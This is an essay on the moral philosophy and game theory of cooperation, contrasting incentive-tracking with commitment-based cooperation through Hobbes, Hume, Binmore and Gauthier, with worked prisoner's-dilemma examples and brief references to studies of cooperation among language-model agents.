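# Cooperation from incentives and cooperation from commitment, in moral theory and in AI agents

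## Two kinds of cooperation and how they come apart

People cooperate when each gives something up to help the others, and all of them end up better off than if each had pursued only their own gain. For example, traders ship the goods they promised, and neighbours share the upkeep of a road. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains much of this by self-interest, since people who break their word tend to suffer for it later. Moral philosophers have disagreed since Hobbes about whether morality requires anything more than this kind of cooperation. The disagreement now matters in practice because software agents built on large language models have begun to deal with one another. Their designers can try to give them incentives to cooperate, or try to train agents that cooperate even without such incentives.

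Two wholesalers, Ines and Ruth, each swap sealed crates with a regular partner every month, and for years both have sent sound goods. Then the market price of sound goods rises, which makes it more profitable to ship spoiled stock and sell the good stock elsewhere. Ines works out that cheating would now earn her more than the future trade she would lose, so she ships spoiled stock. Ruth can do the same sum, but she still ships sound goods. Someone who had watched only the years before the price rise could not have told the two traders apart.

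Ines's cooperation is incentive-tracking, meaning that she stops cooperating when it no longer serves her own payoff. Ruth's is incentive-robust, because within some stated range of circumstances she keeps cooperating even when she would gain more by defecting. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference matters morally or only reflects how far ahead each woman calculates.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

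The simplest model of the wholesalers' position is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play such a game 100 times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners tempted to confess because he wanted to explain the idea to psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). One convenient set of payoffs is as follows.

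| Your points | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| You defect | 3 | 1 |

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same numbers in *CoopEval*, a set of tests for language-model agents, and point out that cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the partner's by 2. Defecting earns a player 3 points instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defecting therefore scores higher whatever the partner does, and two players who both see this end with 1 point each when they could have had 2. Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

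Repetition changes the sum. Suppose that after each round there is a fixed chance, δ, that another round follows. Suppose too that the partner cooperates until cheated and then defects for ever, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. A player who always cooperates with such a partner gets 2 points in every round that takes place. The game reaches its second round with probability δ, its third with probability δ², and so on, so the expected total is

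2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A player who cheats at once gets 3 points in the first round, after which both defect and each round is worth 1 point. The expected total is then

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating does at least as well as defecting when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. The threat of permanent defection is also credible, because once both players are defecting, a player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1. Two players of grim trigger are therefore in equilibrium whenever δ is at least 0.5. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) gives the general threshold as (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for cheating a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. With the numbers above, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5.

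If the price rise lifts the cheater's payoff from 3 to 3.5 and nothing else changes, the threshold becomes (3.5 − 2)/(3.5 − 1) = 0.6. If δ is 0.55, meaning the relationship lasts about 2.2 rounds on average, the two wholesalers now act differently.

| Payoff for cheating a cooperator | Threshold for δ | Expected total from cooperating | Expected total from cheating | Ines | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
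| 3 | 0.5 | 4.44 | 4.22 | cooperates | cooperates |
| 3.5 | 0.6 | 4.44 | 4.72 | defects | cooperates |

Meeting the threshold allows steady cooperation to be an equilibrium but does not guarantee that players will cooperate. Mutual defection from the first round remains an equilibrium of every repeated prisoner's dilemma, so Ines needs some confidence in her partner even in the original game. If she thinks her partner either plays grim trigger or always defects, then at δ = 0.55 opening with cooperation is in her interest only if she puts the chance of grim trigger at 0.82 or more.

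*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) uses this required level of confidence to help explain when people cooperate in the laboratory. It pools the results of 15 papers with some 2,400 subjects. Subjects clearly cooperated more when cooperation could be an equilibrium. By the seventh repeated game, they cooperated in 14 per cent of opening moves when it could not be an equilibrium and 49 per cent when it could, so even then they defected about half the time.

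Below the threshold, Ines gives up steady cooperation in the table, but other bargains are still possible. In the changed game at δ = 0.55, she and a like-minded partner could take turns cheating each other, each earning 3.5 points one round and 0 the next. Even the player who loses first expects 2.76 points from this arrangement, compared with 2.22 from mutual defection. An experiment by Fréchette and Yuksel, which Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, changed the payoffs partway through so that turn-taking could survive in equilibrium but steady cooperation could not. Cooperation fell quickly, and the signs of turn-taking were too faint to judge.

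### What can change, and how far robustness reaches

A higher reward for cheating is the easiest change to see that can make an incentive-tracking agent stop cooperating, but there are others. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of models of large groups, describes how the scope for cooperation depends on the structure of people's dealings, the information they have, and the rewards and punishments available to them. A change in any of these can make such an agent stop cooperating, even if the price of goods stays the same.

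Detection is one such condition. Suppose a partner only sometimes discovers a spoiled crate and otherwise keeps trading. In the original game at δ = 0.55, cheating once gains Ines 1 point immediately but risks 1 point in every later round, worth 1.22 points in all. If the chance of discovery is 0.8, her expected loss is 0.98 points, which is less than the 1 point she gains, so she does better by cheating.

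The expected length of the relation matters in the same way, since δ = 0.45 is already below the original game's threshold. A known last round undermines cooperation more. Neither player has anything to lose by defecting in that round, so both will. Cooperating in the round before then brings no later reward, so both will defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real players mostly ignore this argument until the last few rounds. Impatience has the same effect as a short relation, because a player who values later points less than present ones makes the same calculation as a player who doubts that there will be later rounds. Some theorists therefore suspect that apparent differences of character are differences of time horizon.

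Power affects cooperation through the payoff for mutual defection. Suppose Ines finds other customers, so a breakdown with her old partner now leaves her with 1.5 points a round instead of 1. Her threshold rises to (3 − 2)/(3 − 1.5), about 0.67, while her partner's stays at 0.5. The partner still needs the arrangement and can still threaten to end it, but the threat now deters Ines less.

The partner's conduct can change too. A few spoiled crates, or even a rumour of them, may lower Ines's confidence below the 0.82 she needs.

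No one's cooperation holds under every possible change. Ruth might cooperate when cheating earns her 3.5 points but cheat when it earns her 30, or she might cooperate however much cheating would earn her, as long as someone might find out. The claim that an agent is robust is therefore incomplete until we say which incentive changes, and by how much.

The range need not include partners who cheat. Ruth can respond to spoiled crates by refusing to trade and still be just as robust, because the temptation she resists is to cheat someone who has kept their side of the deal. An agent that cooperated with everyone would score 0 points a round against any cheat. The philosopher David Gauthier builds this condition into his "constrained maximizer", an agent that keeps fair agreements with others disposed to do the same, even when it would gain more by cheating. Peter Danielson wrote a computer program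 that approximates the idea. It cooperates with copies of itself and defects against unconditional defectors.

### Conduct, disposition and motive

People arguing about cooperation often fail to distinguish what an agent does, what it would do, and why it does it. Before the price rise, Ines and Ruth acted the same way, crate for crate. But they differed in disposition, meaning what each would do across a range of circumstances, including some that might never arise. If the price had never changed, this difference would have been just as real, but the accounts would not have shown it.

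The same disposition can rest on different motives. Ruth may think that a promise binds her, or she may be fond of her partner. Or she may believe that God punishes cheats, in which case she calculates as carefully as Ines does and includes a punishment that nobody else can see. *Cooperation without kindness or strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that cooperation out of feeling is dependable between people who are close and weakens without familiarity. A trader moved by affection might therefore refuse to cheat her partner at any price and still cheat a stranger, so her motive would affect how far her robustness extends.

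The gap between conduct and motive also makes AI agents harder to study. Perrault and Wilder (2026) argue in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that many different mechanisms can produce the same cooperative behaviour in AI agents. They give the example of an agent that helps a copy of itself. An agent that values the group for the group's own sake should keep helping when the copy's reward is opposed to its own, while one that helps only because copies usually share its goals should stop. Observing the help doesn't show which explanation is right, so the experimenter has to create a situation in which they predict different choices. Even help that requires a sacrifice is weak evidence, since the agent may expect something in return.

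Perrault and Wilder therefore vary the payoffs, the agent's beliefs about its partner, and the conditions that make cooperation worthwhile for the agent, such as whether others will learn of its choice. Each inference about why the agent cooperates still requires an assumption. For example, if an agent cooperates less in private, we can attribute the drop to the loss of reputational incentives only if we assume that privacy did not also change how much the agent cares about its partner.

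An agent who cooperates for long-term gain is easy to mistake for one who cooperates on principle. Suppose a wholesaler named Clara expects a long relationship, with δ at 0.9, and keeps shipping sound goods after the price rise. Cooperating is worth 20 points to her and cheating 12.5. Because her own payoff never favoured cheating, we can't tell from her steadiness whether she is more like Ines or Ruth. To find out, somebody would have to make cheating worth more to her than cooperating, perhaps by telling her that her partner means to retire next month.

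### Material payoff and utility

The points so far have stood for money or goods, which economists call material payoff. An agent gains or loses material payoff regardless of what it cares about. Utility is a number that represents everything the agent cares about, which may include other people or its own promises. Standard game theory works with utility. Tewolde and colleagues note that their games are real dilemmas only if the payoffs already capture everything the players care about.

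Ruth's behaviour can look like a mistake or perfectly sensible, depending on the choice of measure. If breaking faith with an honest partner troubles her as much as losing 0.3 points, cheating for 3.5 is worth only 3.2 to her. The threshold then drops from 0.6 to about 0.545, and at δ = 0.55 she maximizes her utility by cooperating. If she instead counts her partner's points equally with her own, then in a single round of the original game she gets 4 units of utility from cooperating with a cooperator and 3 from cheating. Against a defector, she gets 3 from cooperating and 2 from defecting. She no longer faces a dilemma, even though the money is unchanged.

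When the material payoffs changed, Ines changed what she did and Ruth did not. With enough ingenuity, one can describe any consistent agent, including Ruth, as maximizing some utility function, but describing both women this way only restates the difference in their behavior. It doesn't show that Ruth is selfish or that she and Ines have the same motives. So "payoff" in the definitions of incentive-tracking and incentive-robust cooperation has to mean material payoff. If it meant utility, no agent that maximizes utility could be robust, by definition.

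### Contractarianism and contractualism

Two philosophical traditions with confusingly similar names treat morality as a kind of agreement. Contractarianism, which descends from Hobbes, holds that moral rules are those self-interested agents would agree to for mutual advantage. Contractualism, which descends from Kant, holds that moral rules are those that one can justify to each person as an equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* counts Gauthier and the economist James Buchanan among the contractarians, and John Rawls and Thomas Scanlon among the contractualists.

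Contractarianism and contractualism differ in the moral assumptions they allow about the parties to an imagined agreement. A contractarian wants to answer someone who asks why she should be moral at all, and so tries to derive moral reasons from non-moral ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* (1996) explains. The derivation would fail if it assumed that the parties already cared about fairness. A contractualist assumes that people have moral standing and asks which principles respect it.

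We should not assign Ines to one heading and Ruth to the other. Contractarians need not believe that real people are egoists. Some follow Hume's advice to design institutions as if everyone were a knave, though they grant that this is false, because rules that work among knaves will also work when people fall short of virtue. Contract theorists call such rules robust because they still work when people are bad, which is different from Ruth staying honest under bad incentives. Critics reply that people who can rely on trust would find knave-proof rules wasteful, and that self-interested agents who talk themselves into moral conduct act for the wrong sort of reasons. Gauthier is also hard to place, since he starts from self-interest and arrives at an agent who keeps her agreements even when she would gain by cheating.

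There are four competing views of the two wholesalers. The most deflationary is that all lasting cooperation is a self-enforcing bargain, and Ruth's looks different only because observers have overlooked some of her incentives. Gauthier holds that it is in a person's own interest to become someone like Ruth, since people who can be trusted under temptation gain access to bargains that others miss. Kantian philosophers hold that cooperation has moral worth only if the agent has some reason for it other than advantage. Philip Pettit thinks its value lies in what an agent would do if circumstances changed, because goods such as friendship and respect require the agent to provide a benefit in various possible circumstances as well as the actual one.

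## The view that cooperation is only a self-enforcing bargain

An agreement is self-enforcing when each party does best by keeping it as long as the others do, so no one has to enforce it from outside. Reductionists, as we can call them, think all lasting cooperation works this way. They expect to find that Ruth stayed honest after the price rise because of an overlooked benefit or a habit that had usually benefited her.

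### Hobbes and the Foole

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes begins with people who have no government and so have good reason to fear one another. They would all gain from agreements, but he thinks words are too weak to make them keep their promises. A promise gets its strength from "fear of some evil consequence upon the rupture". Without a power over both sides, whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, and any reasonable suspicion voids the agreement.

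Hobbes then considers an objection from a sceptic he calls the Foole. The Foole admits that people make covenants and that we may call it unjust to break them. He asks whether it may still be reasonable to break one when doing so benefits the breaker, especially when the gain is large enough to make the breaker safe from everyone else's power, as a throne could. Hobbes's answer covers cases in which the other party has already performed or some power can compel performance. For example, Ines's partner may have delivered a sound crate while hers is still in the warehouse.

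Hobbes argues that in a state of war no one can survive by their own strength, so everyone needs allies. Someone who breaks a covenant thereby declares that he thinks it reasonable to do so, and an alliance will accept or keep him only if its members misjudge him. He cannot foresee or rely on their errors, so the breach is unreasonable even if it happens to turn out well. Zenzinger, in *The Resurgence of the Foole*, describes this as a change in preferences. Looking at one deal alone, the party who moves second would most like to cheat a partner who has already performed. Once they count the loss of future allies, they prefer to perform, so the first party can safely perform first.

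The economist Ken Binmore's *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007) gives Antwerp's diamond market as an example of trade that rests on fear of exclusion. Traders hand each other stones to examine without written contracts, and a trader who falls under suspicion loses access to the market from then on. Hobbes's argument is weaker against a secret breach, such as a wholesaler shipping one spoiled crate and blaming the carrier, because the wholesaler doesn't declare the breach. Hobbes can argue against seizing the throne only by saying that rebels cannot reasonably expect to win and that a successful rebel teaches others to rebel in turn.

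His other answer is a sovereign who punishes breaches so heavily that breaking an agreement is no longer worthwhile. After the price rise, Ines gains 1.5 points at once by cheating a cooperative partner. If a court catches half of all cheats, a fine of more than 3 points outweighs that gain on average, and she does better by cooperating even in a deal she will never repeat. Zenzinger notices that the two answers are hard to combine, because people who can foresee the loss of their allies clearly enough to keep their agreements seem not to need a sovereign.

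Hobbes sees a moral difference between Ines and Ruth. He says that people may keep their word out of fear or out of pride in not needing to break it, but he thinks this pride is too rare to rely on, especially among people who pursue wealth or command. He calls someone who keeps covenants out of fear only "guiltless" and reserves "just" for a person who takes care to act justly and scorns to live by fraud. So he thinks a society cannot depend on people like Ruth, but he still calls their disposition a virtue, which later reductionists are less willing to do.

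### Hume's convention

David Hume explained how cooperation could begin without a sovereign or even a promise. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he compared justice to two men rowing a boat, who row in time because each gains by it if the other does the same. Similarly, people gradually learn to leave one another's goods alone as each finds that restraint benefits him when others show it too. Binmore quotes a passage in which Hume does someone a service without feeling any kindness toward him, because he foresees that the other person will return it in the hope of more. The other person does so, "foreseeing the consequences of his refusal".

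Hume added that moral feeling develops around the convention. Once people see how much everyone depends on it, they sympathize with the victims of cheats and come to disapprove of cheating even when they aren't harmed themselves. A reductionist can therefore accept that Ruth sincerely condemns fraud and still hold that the rule she cares about exists because it serves the people who keep it.

### What the folk theorem proves

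Several game theorists independently proved a general version of Hume's point in the early 1950s, which is why it is called the folk theorem. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff that others can hold her to when she responds as well as possible. In the wholesalers' game, Ines's minimax payoff is 1 point a round, because the worst a partner can do to her is defect, and her best response is to defect too. According to the theorem, players who are patient enough can sustain in equilibrium any pattern of play that gives each of them more than their minimax payoff on average, by threatening to hold anyone who departs from the pattern to that minimum. Binmore adds that they must also expect to keep meeting and be able to monitor one another without much effort.

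The threshold for δ in the repeated prisoner's dilemma comes from one such pattern, steady cooperation. Many other patterns qualify, and some are unfair. Suppose δ is 0.9 in the original game, and Ines and her partner repeat a three-round cycle. Both ship sound goods in the first two rounds, and in the third Ines ships spoiled goods while her partner still ships sound ones. If either departs from the cycle, both defect forever.

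| Arrangement at δ = 0.9 | Ines's expected total | Partner's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Ines cheats every third round | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Both always defect | 10.0 | 10.0 |

In the third round, the partner expects about 12.6 points from accepting the spoiled crate and 10 from refusing it. Neither trader can gain by deviating from the arrangement alone in any other round, so it is as self-enforcing as fair exchange or mutual defection.

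The folk theorem therefore shows that self-interested people can cooperate, but not whether they will or on what terms. *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* draws the same conclusion for societies of any size, whose members must choose among countless ways to order their dealings. A group also might not stay at such an equilibrium after reaching it. No player can gain by departing from it alone, but after a few mistakes the group might drift further away instead of returning. *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* makes this criticism of Binmore, arguing that the folk theorem's equilibria lack dynamic stability when several people play.

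### Binmore on fairness and commitment

Binmore thinks that fairness exists to solve the selection problem. Every day people settle who goes first through a door or who gets a parking space, usually without discussion, and he thinks they use a sense of fairness to do it. He compares early human fairness to the rule in France that cars keep to the right: any shared way to pick an equilibrium is better than none. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* summarizes his further argument that competition between groups favours conventions with efficient results.

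Binmore thinks that evolution, through the sharing of food, gave us a rough version of John Rawls's test of fairness, which asks what rules people would agree to if they did not know what position in society they would occupy. Vampire bats die if they find no blood for several nights, and a bat is much more likely to feed a roostmate that has fed it before. In effect the bats insure one another, and parties to an insurance pact do not know in advance who will be lucky. The economist Robert Sugden, replying to the lecture, doubted that people reason in this way. He argued that drivers at a crossroads give way to whoever arrived first because they expect others to do so, and that they come to see breaches as unfair because breaches harm those who follow the rule. Sugden drops the imagined agreement but keeps the reductive view, so rejecting Binmore's use of Rawls is not enough to refute it.

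Binmore also holds that fairness balances power and does not replace it. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, writes the fair division between two people, A and E, as

(x_A − s_A)/w_A = (x_E − s_E)/w_E,

where x is what each receives, s is what each would have without an agreement, and w is a weight for how worthy their society takes each to be. If A's weight is twice E's, A's gain is twice as large. People pick up these weights from their culture. Over time, Binmore expects, the weights will shift until the fair division is the same as the one A and E would have reached by bargaining face to face with whatever power they had.

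Binmore also denies that a commitment can last if those who keep it would do better by cheating. Rawls relies on a natural duty to comply with just institutions, which Binmore calls wishful thinking. He argues that people copy their more successful neighbours, so a habit of passing up gains should die out. A sovereign cannot enforce the commitment from outside, because judges and police officers are players in the same game, and in the long run they will not perform duties that conflict with their own incentives.

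Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, supports this with laboratory results. Somewhat more than half of subjects cooperate when they first play a prisoner's dilemma, but in games where players can contribute to a public good, about 90 per cent end up contributing nothing. He also cites a survey in which the share of Americans who thought it acceptable to cheat on their taxes rose from 11 to 17 per cent in five years. The head of the tax service attributed the rise to honest people feeling like chumps when they see others cheat. Much cooperation clearly fades when nothing sustains it, but about a tenth of the subjects in the public-good games still contributed at the end, and more than four-fifths of those in the tax survey did not call cheating acceptable.

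### How reductionists explain Ruth

The simplest explanation is that Ruth is like Clara and expects the relationship to last longer than observers suppose. Or she may fear that other traders will hear about a spoiled crate. Binmore notes that most punishments are as slight as a gruffer greeting or a turned shoulder, so an observer could easily overlook them when working out what Ruth stands to lose.

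If Ruth has nothing of this kind to fear, she may have internalized an incentive she met elsewhere. The anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran a public goods game among the Orma, a people of East Africa, and her assistants at once recognized it as *harambee*, the custom of contributing to village projects such as a school. The villagers contributed generously, although the game included no punishment for those who held back. Binmore, who reports the study, thinks they were following a rule that their neighbours enforce in ordinary life. Elsewhere he compares moral rules applied outside their usual setting to a young jackdaw that Konrad Lorenz watched going through the motions of bathing on a marble table. On this account, Ruth stays honest after the price rise because honesty has usually benefited her or the people who taught her.

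Another explanation is sympathy. Binmore accepts that people care about others and traces the feeling to kinship. A new gene in one person has a one-in-eight chance of also being in a full cousin, so natural selection should lead people to count a cousin's welfare at an eighth of their own. Everyone in an ancestral band was related in some way, and he thinks this is why most of us will make small sacrifices even for strangers. Suppose Ruth counts her partner's points at an eighth of her own. After the price rise, mutual cooperation is worth 2.25 to her in each round, mutual defection 1.125, and cheating a cooperator 3.5. Her threshold falls from 0.6 to about 0.53, so at δ = 0.55 she cooperates. Self-interest plus this degree of sympathy is enough to explain everything she has done so far.

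Such explanations, like utility functions in general, can fit any consistent behaviour. Binmore himself raises this problem against economists who fit utility functions to the generosity of laboratory subjects, and asks whether those functions can predict what people do in new situations. Reductionists should face the same test. If only an eighth of sympathy keeps Ruth honest, she will start to cheat once the payoff for cheating rises above about 3.6 points. If she is still honest at 10 points, reductionists have to suppose that she cares about her partner's points more than twice as much as her own, or add some other inner penalty for cheating after the fact.

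David Gauthier objects to the long-run explanation for a different reason. He writes that a person who gives up a gain today to secure a larger one later "exhibits no real constraint", and he thinks morality requires constraint. Zenzinger replies that Hobbes could deny this. In his own answer to the Foole, Gauthier tries to show that people have self-interested reasons to accept constraint.

### The ring of Gyges and the sensible knave

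Fear of losing partners keeps people cooperating only if their partners might find out about a betrayal. In Book II of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells Socrates about a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges of Lydia, who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon claims that anyone with such a ring would act unjustly, because people accept justice only as a compromise. He says they would most like to wrong others without being punished, and most fear being wronged and unable to retaliate. People too weak to get what they want and avoid what they fear therefore agree not to wrong each other. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky 2006) traces contractarianism back to this challenge.

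Hume described a more ordinary case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). His "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, but makes an exception whenever he can profit from a fraud without much damage to the system that benefits him. He can accept everything Hume says about the value of conventions, since one secret fraud hardly weakens them.

Hume replies in part that such people overrate their cunning. They mean to cheat in moderation and in secret, then give in to some larger temptation and lose their reputation for good. Even a small error about the risk of discovery can make cheating a mistake. In the original game at δ = 0.55, a single act of cheating benefits the knave only if the chance of discovery is below about 0.82, so a knave who puts the chance at 0.7 when it is really 0.9 does worse on average by cheating. Hume's reply gives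 an overconfident knave reason to worry, but it does not apply to the owner of the ring, who runs no risk of discovery.

Hobbes told the Foole that a cheat cannot count on other people's errors. To show that people cannot reliably read one another's dispositions, Binmore points to the innumerable accounts of successful deceit in any newspaper. If deceit succeeds that often, some cheats can count on other people's errors after all, which makes Hobbes's reply harder to rely on. But newspapers report only deceivers who were eventually caught, so they are a poor guide to how often cheating benefits the cheat.

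Hume's other reply is that an honest person feels revulsion at treachery and values a clear conscience above anything the knave could gain. He admits that he would struggle to convince someone who lacked this feeling. A reductionist can count the revulsion as a disutility for Ruth, just as sympathy was included in her utility. But this concedes that some people would keep their agreements even while wearing the ring. The two sides would still disagree about whether the revulsion is merely an unpleasant feeling that Ruth avoids, or whether she feels it because she recognizes that her partner has a claim on her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nicholas Southwood raises the related objection that if morality rests on self-interest, wrongdoers have reason to be angry with themselves for acting irrationally but no reason to feel guilt.

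Binmore can accept much of what Glaucon says. He argues that members of foraging societies share food because others punish those who do not, and that they secretly hoard it when they think they can get away with it. His theory predicts that many people would misuse Glaucon's ring of invisibility.

### People with nothing to offer or threaten

A bargain for mutual advantage includes only those whose inclusion benefits the other parties. If Ines's partner in the original game has nothing to send and no way to retaliate, Ines gets 0 points in every round in which she helps and 1 in every round in which she does not, so helping is not in her interest at any value of δ.

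The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists severely disabled people, the global poor and animals among those such a bargain may leave out. Hume accepted a version of this result. He wrote in the *Enquiry* that if we lived among rational creatures too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment, humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice. People not yet born cannot reciprocate either. According to *Why we need future generations*, Gauthier's solution relies on indirect reciprocity between generations whose lives overlap.

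Contractarians have tried to widen the bargain. Lawrence Becker argues that many disabled people already contribute or could do so with suitable accommodation, and that everyone has an interest in insurance that would support them if they could not. But according to the encyclopedia, healthy people who know their risk is low would not agree to pay the same premiums as everyone else. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argue that people who rely on care contribute by trusting their carers, since wider trust makes agreements easier to enforce. Andrew Cohen relies on the sympathies of those who can bargain. If Bob will deal with Jane only on condition that she treats his dog as having moral standing, Jane has duties to the dog itself. But the dog's standing then depends on what Bob happens to care about, so it tracks incentives just as Ines's honesty does. Julia Tanner objects that people may protect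 only certain animals, and only when doing so does not conflict with their narrower interests.

Binmore presents his theory as a description of how fairness norms arose and work, and does not claim that they are good. He thinks it is sometimes pointless to urge a reform before a society is ready for it. He gives ending slavery in the ancient world as one example, since even Aristotle held that barbarians were slaves by nature. People have left the weak out of their bargains often enough that this description should be taken seriously. But if it is only a description, a reductionist cannot use it to show that the difference between Ines and Ruth doesn't matter morally. Explaining how people came to admire steadiness like Ruth's does not settle whether they are right to admire it. A reductionist would also need a premise about what matters morally, and Binmore says that neither he nor anyone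 else has the moral authority to supply one.

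## The view that self-interest recommends keeping agreements when cheating would pay

Like the reductionists, Gauthier starts from the premise that morality has to make sense to people who care only about their own ends. But in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he argues that such people do better if they become like Ruth, and that once they have, it is rational for them to keep an agreement even when cheating would pay.

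### Why egoists do badly together

Gauthier objects to egoism only in situations where people try to anticipate one another. By an egoist he means anyone whose aims have no necessary link with other people's, so an egoist need not be greedy. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) imagines that Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away. If Brian will come unless his father needs him to deliver pizza, Jane only has to judge how likely that is. If Brian wants to come only if Jane does, each has to guess what the other expects, and Gauthier calls their choices strategic. A customer facing posted prices doesn't have to guess in this way, and Gauthier thinks egoism is fully rational in a perfectly competitive market.

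The wholesalers' choices are strategic. In a single round of their game, egoism is what Gauthier calls self-defeating, because two egoists both defect and so do worse by their own standards than two people who keep an agreement.

A long relationship can solve this problem without changing anyone's character, as it does for Clara, but Gauthier wants a solution that also works when no further deals will follow. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, illustrates the difference with a series of deals that has a known end. Straightforward and constrained maximizers may both reciprocate until the last round. The straightforward maximizer then cheats, while the constrained maximizer still cooperates if she expects her partner to be constrained too. Clara is a straightforward maximizer, so if she learns that her partner retires next month, she will send him a spoiled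 crate in their last deal.

Gauthier's case for becoming a constrained maximizer begins with the fact that people make risky exchanges only with those who seem likely to keep their side. He describes people as "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. A constrained maximizer therefore gets some deals that a straightforward maximizer misses, though she earns less in each deal where she could have cheated. If the extra deals are worth more than what she gives up by not cheating, her disposition is more profitable and therefore rational. Gauthier then argues that choices are rational if they come from a rational disposition, so it is rational to keep an agreement even when cheating would pay.

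### When the disposition pays

Gauthier calculates how well people must be able to read one another. He scales the payoffs so that someone who cheats a cooperator gets 1 and the victim gets 0. Non-cooperation gives each party u′, and mutual cooperation gives each the larger u″. A share r of the population are constrained maximizers, the rest are straightforward maximizers, and people meet at random. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for another constrained maximizer with probability q, and he then exploits her. Every other meeting ends in non-cooperation.

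A constrained maximizer can count on u′, plus the gain from successful cooperation, minus the loss from exploitation:

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximizer can count on u′ plus what he makes by exploiting constrained maximizers who misjudge him:

u′ + rq(1 − u′).

Subtracting u′ from both and dividing by rq(u″ − u′) shows that constraint pays when

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

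The first term on the right is the ratio of the gain from cheating to the gain from cooperating. The second reflects the danger from straightforward maximizers and grows as they become more common. In Gauthier's example, u′ is 1/3, u″ is 2/3 and r is 1/2, so the terms are 2 and 1, and p must be more than three times q.

These payoffs are the wholesalers' original points divided by 3. In points, where T is the payoff from cheating a cooperator, the condition becomes p/q > (T − 1) + (1 − r)/r.

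| Payoff for cheating (T) | Share of constrained maximizers (r) | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 11 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 |
| 3 | 90% | 2.1 |
| 3.5 | 50% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 50% | 10 |

If people are fully transparent, q is zero and constraint pays as long as there is anyone else to cooperate with. If they are opaque, a constrained maximizer is as likely to trust a cheat as another constrained maximizer, so p/q is 1. Constraint then never pays, because p/q would have to exceed the right-hand side, which is always greater than 1 in a prisoner's dilemma.

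Real people fall somewhere in between, and the algebra does not determine where. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, notes that Gauthier relies on informal speculation about how translucent people are and how many are already constrained. A skilled liar has a different q from a poor one, so even if constraint benefits people on average, someone good at seeming honest may do better by cheating.

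### What a constrained maximizer withstands

Suppose half of all traders are constrained maximizers, p is 0.8 and q is 0.25. Then p/q is 3.2, which is just high enough for constraint to be advantageous in the original game but too low after the price rise.

| Payoff for cheating | Constrained maximizer's expected points | Straightforward maximizer's expected points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.275 | 1.25 |
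| 3.5 | 1.275 | 1.31 |

If the price rises for a single month, a constrained maximizer still ships sound goods to partners she trusts. She adopted her disposition for all her dealings, and one month in which cheats profit hardly changes the average. On these numbers, cheating could be worth 3.5 points in almost two-fifths of her deals before a disposition to cheat became the better choice. But if the price rises for good, someone choosing a disposition afresh would do better as a cheat. Gauthier's argument therefore supports cooperation that withstands the incentive to cheat in an individual case but still depends on the incentives that made the disposition worth having.

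Whether constrained maximizers do better than straightforward maximizers depends partly on how common they are. Gauthier, who borrows Hobbes's name "Fooles" for straightforward maximizers, admits in a passage Sugden quotes that "in a world of Fooles it would not pay to be a constrained maximizer". With a ratio of 3.2, constrained maximizers do better in the original game only if they make up more than about 45 per cent of the population. After a permanent price rise the threshold is about 59 per cent, so in a population split evenly between the two types, constraint would be advantageous before the rise but not after it.

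Above the line, constrained maximizers do better than their neighbours, so their habit of passing up gains should spread as people copy whoever is more successful. Binmore's conclusion that such a habit must die out therefore doesn't follow for every population. But cheats also gain by learning to look trustworthy. Each one who succeeds raises q and so lowers the ratio, and a population that was safe at a ratio of 3.2 may not be safe at 2.5. Gauthier needs some reason to think that people will go on detecting cheats as fast as cheats learn to hide.

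The argument also leaves open how general the disposition should be. Ines might be disposed to ship sound goods when cheating is worth 3 points and spoiled goods when it is worth 3.5. If half the traders at each payoff are constrained and the ratio is 3.2, this selective disposition earns more than constraint at both payoffs. Ruth's wider loyalty would earn her more only if traders who noticed such an exception refused to deal with her however much cheating was worth.

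### From a rational disposition to a rational act

Suppose Ines has become a constrained maximizer and her partner's crate of sound stock has just arrived. Her disposition has already secured his cooperation in this deal. She would now be better off shipping spoiled stock in return, so Gauthier has to explain why it would be rational not to.

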